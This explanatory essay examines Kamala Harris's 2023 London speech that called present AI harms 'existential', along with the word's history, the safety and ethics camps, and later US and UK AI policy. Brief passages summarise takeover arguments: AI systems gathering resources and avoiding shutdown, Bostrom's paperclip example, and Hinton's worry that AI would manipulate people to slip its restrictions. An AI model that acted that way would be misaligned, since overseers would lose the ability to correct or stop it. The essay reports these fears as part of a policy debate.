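# Calling present AI harms "existential": Kamala Harris's 2023 London speech and the dispute over the word

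## What "existential" meant before the speech

On 1 November 2023 Kamala Harris, then Vice President of the United States, gave a speech in London on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). She asked whether losing a health plan because of a faulty algorithm is not "existential" for the patient. For two decades, one group of researchers had used "existential risk" as a technical term for threats to the entire human future, and they feared that advanced AI was one such threat. Another group studied the harm AI systems were already causing, such as discrimination, fabricated images and lost work, and some of its members argued that talk of extinction drew attention away from that harm. Harris entered this dispute by using the first group's word for the kind of harm the second group studied.

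The word "existential" does not specify whose existence is in question. It literally means "of or pertaining to existence", and Grammarphobia's *An existential question* (2015), a column on word history, traces it to a 1693 translation of an essay on whether it is better not to be than to be miserable. Existentialism, the philosophy of Kierkegaard and later of Sartre, tied the word to individuals and their free choices. Merriam-Webster's *Trending* (2020) dates the phrase "existential threat" to the 1960s. Its early example, from a Florida newspaper of March 1967, is about women entering their thirties and the meaning of their lives. Writers applied the word to individual lives well before philosophers made it a term for the fate of the human species.

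"Existential" has a strict sense, which covers only threats to humanity or civilization as a whole, and a wide sense, which also covers threats to the life, livelihood or survival of a person, group or institution.

### The technical term

The strict sense comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford. *Existential Risks* (2002) defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly, and reserved the term for those that rank worst on both. An existential risk must therefore threaten humankind as a whole with a loss from which it cannot recover.

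Bostrom did not count a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan as an existential risk, because humanity's potential would survive it. He also excluded a conventional world war and a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade. He called these last two "extremely horrible events", but humanity could eventually recover from them.

Humanity can suffer an existential catastrophe without going extinct. When Bostrom revised the scheme in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he listed four classes, starting with extinction. In the second, permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches "technological maturity", roughly the greatest economic productivity and control over nature that are feasible. In the third, it reaches maturity, but in a form that is dismally and irremediably flawed. In the fourth, it reaches maturity in good shape but later ruins its prospects permanently.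 Stagnation includes a case in which progress levels off somewhat above today's level, perhaps because a stable world regime blocks new technology. That would count as an existential catastrophe even if everyone alive were at least as comfortable as people are now. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life that originated on Earth, so our descendants could become another species without any catastrophe.

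Bostrom draws the line there because the future could be so large. He quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the second and third outcomes was far greater than the difference between the first and second, because only the third ends human history. Bostrom calculates that if at least a billion people can live on Earth at any time for another billion years, the future could hold at least 10^16 human lives of normal length. Reducing the risk of losing them by one millionth of one percentage point is then worth 100 million lives in expectation. The calculation assumes, as he openly states, that the value of lives adds up and that a life counts the same whenever it is lived and whether or not it has begun. A reader who rejects these assumptions can still accept the definition,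 but not Bostrom's main reason for ranking existential risks so far above everything else.

Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, gave a shorter definition in his book *The Precipice* (2020). An existential catastrophe is "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", and an existential risk is one that threatens such a catastrophe. Extinction destroys that potential, and so does a collapse without recovery. *Are existential risks just about humanity*, a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, draws mainly on *The Precipice* and quotes Ord's gloss that "humanity" should include any new kinds of moral agents that humans give rise to. Ord also requires a single decisive event. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) disputes this condition, arguing that many smaller AI harms might together cause a collapse.

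Even specialists did not always use the full definition. Bostrom remarked in 2013 that most discussion had dealt with extinction alone. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, made the same complaint and cited the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, whose website referred to a risk to "the existence of our entire species". In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves considers human extinction as a first definition and finds at least two problems with it. The safety researchers' reference entry, the Alignment Forum's *Existential risk*, gives permanent global totalitarianism as an example alongside extinction. Outside these circles, the broader meaning was mostly lost, and "existential" in talk about AI came to mean human extinction.

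### Threats to states, industries and the climate

Politicians and journalists were broadening the term while philosophers were narrowing it. Securitisation theory, a school of thought in international relations, studies how leaders present something as a matter of security, and it helps explain why the term is so easy to broaden. One of its central ideas is the "referent object", which LibreTexts' *The Basics of Securitisation Theory* describes as the thing that faces the threat and needs protection. This is the state in military affairs, identity in social affairs, and the ecosystem or an endangered species in environmental affairs. Every claim of an existential threat therefore needs a referent object, and speakers often assume one without naming it.

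In the American debate over terrorism after 2001, an "existential" threat usually meant a threat to the existence of the United States. Cato Unbound's *Terror Theology* (2006) ridiculed the belief that terrorists posed such a threat as closer to religion than to policy analysis. Michael Chertoff, the Secretary of Homeland Security, still spoke of a "significant existential" threat in 2008, according to an article in The Guardian, and Bruce Riedel, who had advised the Obama administration, called the danger from al-Qaida existential in 2009. But in October 2014 Vice President Joe Biden denied that the country faced any existential threat, and President Obama did the same a few months later.

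In *Obama Says Terrorism Is Not an Existential Threat*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2015) called Obama's point "blindingly obvious". But Obama had spoken of threats to the United States and the world order, whereas Schneier's examples of real existential threats (climate change, a comet, intelligent robots taking over, engineered viruses) were threats to humanity. He added that car accidents, handguns and heart disease, which kill tens of thousands of people each year, are not existential threats either. Harris challenged nearly the same position with her question eight years later.

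In Israeli politics, "existential" referred to the threat of a nuclear Iran to the Jewish state. Leslie's doctoral thesis, *Fear and Insecurity* (2019), describes how Israeli leaders built up this account over years. Prime Minister Netanyahu usually said that a nuclear Iran threatened the rest of the world too. In February 2015 the journalist James Fallows objected that the word now "obscures more than it clarifies", in an Atlantic article excerpted in Daily Kos' *On 'Existential' Threats*. To make American readers feel Israel's position, Elsner (2012), in *Israel's Iran Dilemma*, wrote that they, their families, their city, their country and their nation could all vanish at any moment. Elsner's list includes the individual only because a bomb that destroyed the nation would kill her too, whereas cancelling one person's health plan does not threaten the nation.

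Even when the threat was to a state, people disagreed about what would count as the state's end. Steve Saideman, a professor of international affairs at Carleton University in Canada, limited the term to nuclear annihilation, so he counted Russia as an existential threat but not France, which has nuclear weapons but isn't hostile. Winter, Michael and Shiloah (2020), in *Introduction*, a study for an Israeli security institute, included international boycott and the disintegration of Israeli society among the scenarios that could become existential. Kucherenko (2023), in *Existential Threat as a Casus Belli*, thinks the phrase should play no part in the case for war because nobody can say unambiguously when a state has died.

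By the mid-2010s the phrase "existential threat" had spread far beyond security. Dot Wordsworth (2015), in *Existential threat*, a language column in The Spectator, called it a cliché and, quoting one writer's "existential threat of global warming", asked whose existence was in danger. An essay excerpted by the blog Hot Air (2017) already applied the phrase to AI in both of the senses relevant here. It said that Elon Musk thought AI might be an existential threat to humanity, and that some medical professionals thought it was one to the field of human radiologists, who feared that software would replace them. The essay also described Uber as an existential threat to taxi services, regulation as one to Uber, and brain injuries as one to American football.

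Dictionary.com made "existential" its word of the year in December 2019. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Dictionary.com chooses 'existential' as word of the year* (2019) listed climate change, gun violence, the nature of democracy and Forky, an anxious plastic spork in a children's film, among the reasons. John Kelly, an editor at the site, said the data reflected people "grappling with our survival, both literally and figuratively". In *Runner-up Word of the Year*, the emergency-management columnist Eric Holdeman (2019) wrote that he first encountered the word in discussions of climate and then began hearing it in politics, where something was an existential threat to "you fill in the blank".

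The strict and political senses of "existential" came into public conflict over climate change. In the Grist article *Climate change is a catastrophe. But is it an 'existential threat'?*, Osaka and Yoder (2020) noted that Bernie Sanders, Elizabeth Warren, Joe Biden and Pete Buttigieg had all used the phrase while seeking the Democratic nomination. Their answer was "likely not" by the scientific definition, because warming is not expected to threaten the survival of the entire species, though they added that the species' survival is about the lowest bar one could set. Harris also called climate change an existential threat, in the vice-presidential debate of October 2020, and lookups of "existential" at Merriam-Webster rose by 8,000%.

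During the pandemic, the strict sense of the word also served a political purpose. The World Today's *An exponential existential threat to clarity* (2021) quotes a rhetorical question from The Daily Telegraph about whether the virus was "an existential threat to humanity". The question was part of an argument against excessive restrictions, which used the high bar for the word as a reason to do less about a disease that was killing people. Critics of extinction talk fear that it will have much the same effect on the response to present AI harms.

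People were using "existential" for threats to many different things long before Harris did. Candid Camera's *Roll Over Kierkegaard, It's All 'Existential'* (2022) found journalists applying the word to the American Republic, Bitcoin and giant sequoias, which were said to be at "existential risk" from wildfire, the same phrase philosophers use. Still, nearly all of these are collectives or institutions. According to Dictionary.com, an *existential threat* can be to a country, an ideology or a business, and people generally reserve the phrase for threats of massive scale. Applying the word to one patient without health cover was unusual even by the loose standards of political speech.

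### The safety camp and the ethics camp

The safety camp consists of researchers and advocates who prioritize catastrophic or extinction-level risk from advanced AI. Kasirzadeh traces this concern from the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863 through Alan Turing to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Bostrom in this century. The usual argument is that a machine of any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal, and that nearly every goal would give it reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. In Bostrom's well-known example, a superintelligent system told to make paperclips wipes out humanity in the course of making them. Several prominent figures in this camp are also effective altruists, who try to work out where effort does the most good, or longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future.

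The ethics camp gives priority to present harms, civil rights and corporate power. Its members study software that discriminates by race or sex, mass surveillance, the spread of false content and the displacement of workers. Among its best-known researchers is Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work with Joy Buolamwini on bias in face-analysis software. Kasirzadeh suggests that the rift between the camps arose because they developed around different kinds of AI system and because some people on the ethics side find effective altruism and longtermism objectionable or irrelevant. The word "existential" was part of the rift before Harris's speech. Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google to speak about the dangers of AI, told CNN in 2023 that his concerns were different from Gebru's, which he did not consider "existentially serious".

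Many people belong to neither camp, and many belong to both. Kasirzadeh is a fair example of someone in both, since she has published on manipulation by AI systems and on existential risk. The labels describe which danger someone puts first, and that person may still think the other is real.

### The extinction statement and the Bletchley summit

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leaders from Meta. The preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023),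 said that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a short statement might open up discussion.

The sentence does not contain the word "existential", and it mentions only extinction, so it covers less than Bostrom's definition. Reporters added the word. For example, Vincent wrote of "a potential existential threat to humanity" in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, a report for Australia's ABC. Critics immediately responded, TechTarget reported, that society should deal with the bias in existing AI instead. The press release was meant to forestall that response. It said that the signatories included ethicists and legal scholars, and that it was crucial to address the harms people around the world were already feeling.

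Five months later, on 26 October, British prime minister Rishi Sunak quoted the statement in full in a speech at the Royal Society (*Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023). He warned that in the most unlikely but extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely, but he told the public not to lose sleep over it and said that some experts thought it would never happen. He also announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models for risks ranging from bias and misinformation to the most extreme, and discussed the international summit he would host the following week.

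The summit took place on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park. The UK government wanted to bring states, AI companies, researchers and civil society groups together over the risks of "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day. Its guidance, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), focused on two kinds of risk. One was misuse, such as using AI to prepare a biological or cyber attack, and the other was loss of control over advanced systems that people would want aligned with their values. The government left bias, misinformation and mass automation to other forums, including the OECD and the Council of Europe, but insisted that it was not minimising them. Yet the same document defined AI safety as the prevention of harms to "individuals, groups, organisations, nations or globally". That definition covers the harm to the patient who loses his health plan,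 even though it falls outside the two kinds of risk the summit was called to discuss.

Objections to this scope began weeks before the delegates arrived. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* reported calls for the summit to go beyond frontier AI soon after the government published its plans in September. The agenda loosened somewhat at the summit. According to the chair's statement, published by the UK government, participants regarded misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability as "particularly pressing", but they also had a substantive discussion of AI's wider effects on society.

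## What Harris said in London, and the policy that followed

Harris gave the speech at the US Embassy in London, not at the summit, on the afternoon of the summit's first day. The audience of about 250 included former prime minister Theresa May. Bilbassy-Charters (2023), who covered the event for the rest of the press in *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 1, 2023*, timed the speech at fifteen minutes. Harris was due at Bletchley Park the next day, and she told the embassy audience she would use the occasion to speak "more broadly" about the principles behind American work on AI.

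### The passage

The official transcript of Harris's speech, *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), contains the word "existential" six times, all in one short passage near the beginning. Harris had just listed what AI might do for medicine, farming and the climate, and then turned to the "profound harm" it might also cause.

Harris first named cyberattacks on a scale beyond anything seen before, and bioweapons formulated with AI that "could endanger the lives of millions". She said people often call these the existential threats of AI because they could endanger "the very existence of humanity". She did not dispute this strict sense of the word. She called the threats profound "without question" and said they demanded global action.

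Her examples fit the strict sense loosely. A bioweapon that killed millions would be among the worst events in history, but humanity would survive it, so it would fall outside Bostrom's definition. People who study extinction worry about engineered pathogens because they might kill far more, but Harris spoke of millions. Someone who learned the term from her speech could reasonably conclude that an existential threat is one that kills a very large number of people.

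She also said nothing about humans losing control of AI, which was the safety camp's central fear and half of what her hosts had gathered people to discuss. Both examples of the "existential threats" she set beside present harms were cases of misuse, with a human attacker using AI as a weapon.

Harris then turned to "additional threats" that were already causing harm and "which, to many people, also feel existential". Taken by itself, this is a modest claim. It concerns how a harm seems to the people who suffer it, and a researcher who uses "existential" only in the strict sense could agree with it.

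She followed it with four questions. When a faulty algorithm gets a senior kicked off his healthcare plan, she asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfake photographs (realistic fakes made with AI), and about the family of a young father wrongly imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. Finally, she asked whether it was not existential "for democracy" when a flood of AI-enabled misinformation leaves people around the world unable to tell fact from fiction.

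Harris had now dropped the word "feel" and was asking whether these harms *are* existential, in a form that expects the answer yes. The only caution left from the earlier wording was the word "for", which ties each harm to a particular person or group. This is the wide sense of "existential", and she reached it in two steps that are easy to miss when listening. She moved from what the harm feels like to what it is, and from humanity to whoever is harmed. A later section considers whether an argument can support the second step.

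Harris asked whether AI harms were "existential" for two individuals, a family and democracy. In the facial-recognition case she asked about the prisoner's family rather than the prisoner himself, presumably because she was thinking of what his absence does to the people who depend on him. Her question about democracy stayed within ordinary political usage, but applying the word to the patient, the woman and the family stretched its meaning.

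Job loss is not among the four examples, although it is one of the present harms that critics of AI raise most often. Harris later announced that ten foundations had committed $200 million to purposes that included protecting workers' rights, but she never described losing a job to AI as existential.

Some of Harris's wording would let her back away from a stronger claim. She asked questions without asserting the answers, and she spoke of existential "threats", a looser political phrase, rather than using Bostrom's term, "existential risk". A critic can fairly say that she applied the safety camp's adjective to something else, but not that she called a cancelled health plan an existential risk.

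Harris drew a definition of AI safety from the four questions. To define it, she said, "we must consider and address the full spectrum of AI risk", in which she included threats to humanity as a whole and to individuals, communities, institutions and the most vulnerable populations. The definition drops the word "existential" and lists separately the threats that the questions had grouped under it. It does not rank them, and Harris said only that "we must manage all these dangers", which does not help an official who has the money or staff to address only some of them.

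The British guidance for the summit had defined AI safety about as broadly as Harris did, so her definition was also less of a challenge to her hosts than it may have sounded. The two governments differed over how much of that range an international meeting should cover.

### "Existential to whom?"

Shortly before Harris spoke, a White House official sent reporters a briefing note, which Bilbassy-Charters reproduced. It is the best evidence of what Harris's staff meant by the passage. The official wrote that many people in the policy debate wanted governments and companies to have "an overriding focus" on catastrophic threats. The United States agreed that those risks were profound, the official wrote, but Harris was using her visit to argue for also acting on harms "happening here and now". She believed "we can and must address both categories of harm".

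The official added that Harris "has often asked: existential to whom?" The official said the catastrophic risks in the headlines "are existential to humanity", while the harms people suffer now "can feel existential to individuals". The change of verb from "are" to "feel" reserved the strict sense of "existential" for the catastrophic risks. Harris's opening sentence on present harms kept this distinction, but her four questions dropped it. The excerpts that the White House released in advance included the sentence with "feel" and left out the questions.

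In the note, "existential to whom?" comes just before questions about whose biases go into the code, who benefits from speedy adoption, who suffers the harms most acutely, and who has been at the table. In that context, the question is more about power than about the meaning of a word. Harris was objecting that the people setting priorities for AI policy were worrying about a danger to everyone while particular groups were already being harmed. Someone can accept that complaint and still think "existential" is the wrong word for the harm.

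The day before, on 31 October, Senator Ed Markey, Representative Sara Jacobs and 21 other members of Congress had sent her a letter along similar lines (Senator Markey's office, 2023). They asked Harris to promote "an inclusive definition of AI safety" at the summit and pointed her to "AI Safety on Whose Terms?", an article in *Science* by Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson. They called mitigating global security risks "an important priority" and said existing harms to workers, consumers and marginalized communities also needed urgent attention. They wanted her to raise the effect of automated decisions on housing, credit, employment, education and criminal justice.

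The signatories did not use the word "existential", and nothing they asked for required it. They listed "loss of human control and oversight" among the summit's subjects, a topic Harris left out even though the letter had raised it. Her speech met their main request, for a broad definition, but it is hard to credit the letter with that. The letter was one day old when she spoke, her staff said she had often asked "existential to whom?" before, and only her facial-recognition example falls clearly within the letter's list of concerns.

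Harris went further at Bletchley on 2 November, when she summed up her speech for reporters. In Harris (2023), *Remarks by the Vice President in an Exchange with Reporters in Bletchley*, she says that we should define existential threats "not only by what they may be but who they may harm", and that the definition "may differ depending on who is involved and how it rolls out". She states the wide sense more plainly here than anywhere in the speech. She doesn't mention feelings, and she makes the meaning of the term depend on the victim.

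One of the reporters then told Harris she had warned that AI-generated disinformation "is an existential threat to democracy", which turned her rhetorical question into an assertion. Harris neither objected nor repeated the word "existential". She said misinformation and disinformation were among the greatest threats to democracy, and recalled her time on the Senate committee that investigated Russian interference in the 2016 election.

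Her office described the full spectrum differently the next day. Green (2023), in *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 2, 2023*, relays a briefing on what Harris would tell other leaders in the first closed session. In it, a White House official listed the full spectrum as threats to "individuals, communities, institutions, and democracy". The list omitted humanity as a whole, which had come first in the previous day's definition. The official may have been using shorthand, or may have assumed that a summit on frontier AI needed no reminder of the largest dangers. Green also reports that Harris, as she arrived, answered a shouted question about whether the summit would make a difference but ignored a second one about whether AI would "exterminate us". Politicians often ignore shouted questions, so little can be inferred from her silence.

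### What the newspapers made of it

The New York Times ran the strongest headline, "Existential Harm From A.I.? It's Already Here, Says Harris". It used the wide sense of "existential" without any of her qualifications, omitting "feel" and "for him", and reported her question as a statement.

Other outlets were milder. The White House's round-up of that day's coverage, *In Major Speech, VP Harris Outlines Administration's Vision*, also lists The Hill ("Harris unveils steps to curb AI risk"), a bland line from The Washington Post about plans to address AI safety concerns, and an Associated Press report. The AP's original headline for that report, Chan and Lawless's *UK summit tackles the risks from cutting-edge AI* (2023), added that Harris wanted more done "right now". Of the four outlets, only the Times put the disputed word at the top. The White House chose the list, so it is not a fair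 sample of the press, but the administration would hardly have included the Times's report if it disliked that reading.

The British coverage mostly used the phrase "full spectrum". The Independent published Hughes (2023), *Vice president Harris sets out measures to limit risk*, at 9:22 a.m., hours before the speech, with a headline about an "existential" AI threat. After the speech it published *Vice president Harris sets out measures to tackle 'full spectrum'* and distinguished "everyday threats" from threats to the human race in the summary line. Reuters' *US Vice President Harris calls for action on "full spectrum"* (2023) also used the phrase in its headline.

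In the body of their stories, reporters often used "existential" only in its strict sense, even when describing a speech that used it more broadly. *Nations pledge to work together to contain 'catastrophic' risks of artificial intelligence* (Chan and Lawless, 2023), a version of the agency's story on the website of the American broadcaster PBS, reported that Harris wanted action on the whole range of risks, "not just existential threats" such as bioweapons. It also quoted her on "societal harms that are already happening", words that appear in the White House official's note but not in the transcript of the speech. So some of what readers took for the speech came from the briefing, which distinguished the two kinds of harm more carefully than Harris did.

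Few press reports mentioned the wrongly imprisoned father. Reuters, The Independent, and Chan and Lawless all reported the cases of the patient and the woman threatened with deepfakes, but not his. His case was the only one of the four that involved imprisonment by the state, and it was the closest to the research on biased face-analysis software for which the ethics camp is best known.

Reuters reported that some British executives and lawmakers suspected Washington of trying to overshadow Sunak's summit, partly because Harris had invited research groups to a closed event at the embassy that might make them leave Bletchley early. Sachin Dev Duggal, who founded an AI firm in London, said this "undermines the core focus here". British officials denied that they minded. That evening at Downing Street, Sunak told Harris on camera that her speech had been "incredibly significant".

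### One institute for both kinds of harm

In the speech, Harris announced a US AI Safety Institute. According to *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023), the White House fact sheet for the trip, the institute would be part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. It would develop ways to evaluate and reduce "dangerous capabilities" in AI models, partly by red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults. It would also write technical guidance for regulators on topics such as labeling AI-generated content, protecting privacy and reducing "harmful algorithmic discrimination".

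The institute was to cover more or less the full spectrum of AI risk, but the White House treated testing a model for dangerous capabilities and advising a regulator on discrimination as separate tasks. Advising a regulator would also help victims less directly. If an algorithm wrongly cut off a patient's health cover, the institute could have produced guidance that a regulator might later use, but the regulator would still have had to act.

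The American and British governments had both settled on broad institutes before Harris gave her speech, and nothing suggests that the speech led to the American one. Harris told reporters at Bletchley that its creation was part of the executive order on AI that President Biden had signed on 30 October, two days before the speech. Sunak had announced Britain's institute, which had a similar scope, a few days before the order.

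### Rights, safety and the size of the harm

Officials had also drafted the federal government's rules on its own use of AI before the speech, since the White House released the draft for public comment that day. The final version, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), came out on 28 March 2024 and set minimum safeguards for two categories of AI. Shalanda Young ran the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how federal agencies operate.

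Harris called AI "rights-impacting" when its output is a principal basis for a decision about a specific person or entity. The decision must have a legal, material, binding or similarly significant effect on civil rights, liberties or privacy; on equal opportunities, for instance in housing, insurance and employment; or on access to critical government services, including healthcare. AI is "safety-impacting" when its output produces an action, or is a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect the safety of human life or well-being, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets.

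Young's categories of rights and safety do not match the White House official's division between harm to individuals and catastrophe. Her definition of safety includes serious injury, harassment and mental health, in "both individual and community aspects". Her list of uses that agencies must presume to be safety-impacting runs from the medical diagnosis of one patient to the control systems of nuclear reactors and the handling of biological agents. She sorted harms by kind, whatever their scale, while Harris's staff had sorted them by scale and by whether they had happened yet. The administration used both divisions within five months, and neither document connects them.

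It is instructive to look for Harris's examples in the memo:

- Decisions about health insurance appear on both lists, so an agency that used AI to allocate care under a public program had to treat the system as a matter of rights and of safety at once.
- Facial recognition and the identification of criminal suspects are on the rights list.
- Copying a person's likeness or voice without consent is on the rights list too, and harassment and abuse count under safety.
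- Maintaining the integrity of elections is on the safety list.

All four subjects appear in the memo, but it offered much less protection than the match suggests. Young's rules bound only federal agencies in their own use of AI, and exempted national security systems. They did not apply to abusive partners, private insurers, city police forces or foreign propagandists. The memo could help the senior if a federal program had dropped him, and the prisoner if federal agents had arrested him, but it could not help the woman in Harris's question. An agency's chief AI officer could also set the presumption aside for a particular system, with a written justification.

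Young's categories also left out threats to humanity as a whole, which is reasonable for a memo about how agencies run their software. So the most detailed federal rules to come out of that week dealt with the risks that Harris had said people were neglecting.

### What changed in 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's order at the start of his second term, in January 2025. *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, an analysis from the Washington think tank Brookings, says this nullified the order but did not undo what agencies had already done under it. On his third day in office, Trump signed another order that began a review of the inherited policies. Young's rules therefore remained in force after the revocation, but only for a few months.

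In April 2025 OMB replaced them and merged the two categories into one. AI is now "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on a person's civil rights or privacy; access to programs such as education, housing and insurance; access to critical government services; human health and safety; critical infrastructure or public safety; or strategic assets. ML Strategies, a government-relations firm, described the old scheme as "multi-tiered" and the new one as a single category. "Multi-tiered" is slightly misleading, because rights and safety were kinds of harm rather than levels of it, but the firm is right about the new scheme. The same label and minimum practices now cover both a patient's insurance claim and the failure of a power grid.

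The Trump administration went further than Biden's in putting individual and large-scale harm into one category. It did this to simplify the rules for agencies, and there is no sign that anyone had Harris's definition in mind.

The practices are mostly familiar. Agencies have to test a high-impact system before using it, assess its effects in writing, monitor it, train its operators and make sure humans can intervene. People affected by a decision must have access to a timely human review and, where appropriate, a chance to appeal. That requirement matters more to the senior in Harris's example than whether the harm is called "existential". OMB gave agencies a year, until April 2026, to document that they had met the requirements, and told them to stop using any high-impact system that fell short. It also allowed exceptions, including waivers and an exemption for small pilot programs.

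The list of uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact still includes health insurance, the identification of suspects and facial recognition, but no longer includes copying someone's likeness or protecting elections. That leaves two of Harris's subjects on the list and removes two, although the list is not exhaustive and an agency could still find that a removed use meets the general definition. In a smaller change, OMB dropped equity, but not fairness, from Young's list of things that reliance on AI could damage.

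The AI Safety Institute changed more: on 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The center would stay within NIST and keep testing models under voluntary agreements with their developers. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) likewise reported that it would still evaluate safety and vulnerabilities, while paying more attention to the potential of commercial systems.

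The center's scope became much narrower. The department said it would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and would look for backdoors and other hidden malicious behavior in foreign adversaries' AI systems. The announcement does not mention discrimination, privacy or the labeling of AI-generated content, all of which were in the November 2023 plans.

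The center's list kept cyberattacks and bioweapons, which Harris had put first in London as examples of the "existential threats of AI", and dropped the harms to individuals. This was not a return to the strict sense of "existential", however. Lutnick was concerned with threats to the United States rather than to humanity, and his standard of "demonstrable" is hard to apply to a danger that would occur only once. Neither his announcement nor Harris's speech mentioned loss of control. He was using something like the older political sense, in which the threat that counts is a threat to the country.

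Britain had made a similar move in February 2025. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would study serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons or to carry out cyberattacks. Yet the government also gave it a new team on criminal misuse, to work on subjects including AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, which harm particular people in a way similar to Harris's deepfake example. So Britain dropped bias but kept the harms to individuals that the police and the security services deal with.

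Kyle's announcement came in the same week as the AI Action Summit in Paris, the third in the series that began at Bletchley. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) observed that policymakers there moved away from the two earlier meetings' focus on existential risk, and approved of the change because other harms were more urgent. Harris's influence does not easily explain this shift, since the British institute retreated from bias in the same month. By the middle of 2025, extinction had slipped down the international agenda, both institutes had dropped discrimination from their priorities, and national security had gained at the expense of both concerns. The officials who made these changes did not give her speech as a reason.

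### Harris in Seoul, October 2026

Harris, by then out of office, returned to the subject on 14 October 2026 at the Asan Institute for Policy Studies, a think tank in Seoul. Shim (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Kamala Harris warns window closing for AI safeguards, urges US-China cooperation*, that she called for immediate action against three existential dangers: cybersecurity threats, AI-enabled weapons, and systems that escape human control. "My concern is that the window is shutting," she said of the chance to put safeguards in place. She wanted the United States to work with China on international rules despite their rivalry, and she insisted that AI developers had to be included.

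The new list of three dangers includes loss of control, which Harris passed over in London in 2023. Shim's account does not mention the patient, the threatened woman, the prisoner's family or democracy. Each of these three dangers threatens whole populations or everyone, and AI that humans can no longer control is the standard example of an existential risk in the strict sense. Cyberattacks are a less obvious candidate, as they were in 2023.

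Harris may still use "existential" in the wide sense. A short news story about an appearance at a foreign-policy institute is weak evidence of what she left out, and an audience in Seoul had more reason to ask about weapons and China than about American health insurance. Shim also paraphrased the adjective rather than quoting it. The Straits Times' *Kamala Harris warns window closing for AI safeguards, urges US-China cooperation* (2026) lists the same three dangers in its summary without calling them existential. Newsradio 600 KOGO's *Kamala Harris Calls For International AI Standards* (2026) adds that she proposed a federal oversight body and a treaty, but the station tagged that item as AI-assisted, so it needs better support before anyone relies on it.

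The addition is easier to interpret than the omissions, because a politician may leave out the cancelled health plan for lack of time, but she has to decide to mention machines escaping human control. In London, Harris had described the largest dangers of AI only as things people might do with it.

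## Others who have called present harms existential

Critics of AI companies had been arguing over the word for six months when Harris asked whether a cancelled health plan is not existential for the patient. They differed widely on who or what was threatened, from people falsely arrested to whole professions and the human capacity for judgment. They also disagreed about the word's strict sense, a threat to humanity's survival. Some accepted that AI might pose such a threat and gave the word an additional meaning. Others thought that threat imaginary and used the word instead for harms they could document. A few were joking, and relied on their audience expecting "existential" to mean the end of the human race.

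### Hinton, Gebru and Whittaker

The dispute over individuals and marginalized groups became public on 2 May 2023, when Jake Tapper interviewed Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google, for CNN (2023). Hinton said that a machine much smarter than people would have learned from us how to manipulate and would use that skill to get around our restrictions. Tapper then brought up earlier whistleblowers, naming Timnit Gebru, and asked whether Hinton wished he had supported them. Google had fired Gebru in 2020 after she refused to withdraw a paper on the harm AI does to marginalized people.

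Hinton replied that these were "rather different concerns from mine". He said they "aren't as existentially serious" as the idea of machines becoming more intelligent than us and taking over. He did not deny that Gebru's concerns could be serious in other ways.

Later in the interview he gave a practical reason for setting a takeover apart. If AI took over, he said, "we're all in the same boat", as in a nuclear war, so the United States and China should be able to agree on preventing a takeover. He thought it would be very hard to agree on other dangers, such as wars fought with robots, where one side could hope to gain. Hinton used "existential" in the strict sense throughout, including when he told Reuters, in remarks reported by Fortune (2023), that he was "in the camp that thinks this is an existential risk".

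Margaret Mitchell, who had helped lead Google's AI ethics team and lost her job there soon after Gebru did, responded to Hinton the next day, criticizing his priorities but not his choice of words. *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings* (O'Brien, 2023), an Associated Press report, quotes her calling it "a privilege" that Hinton could skip over discrimination, hate speech and nonconsensual pornography "to worry about something farther off".

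In an interview from the same month, Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*, Meredith Whittaker found it "stunning" that someone would say that present harms aren't existential. She said that Black people, women, disabled people and precarious workers feel those harms most acutely. Whittaker is president of the Signal Foundation, the non-profit behind the encrypted messaging app. She left Google in 2019 after organizing employees against a contract for military drone software. She says the company forced her out, but Google says she chose to leave.

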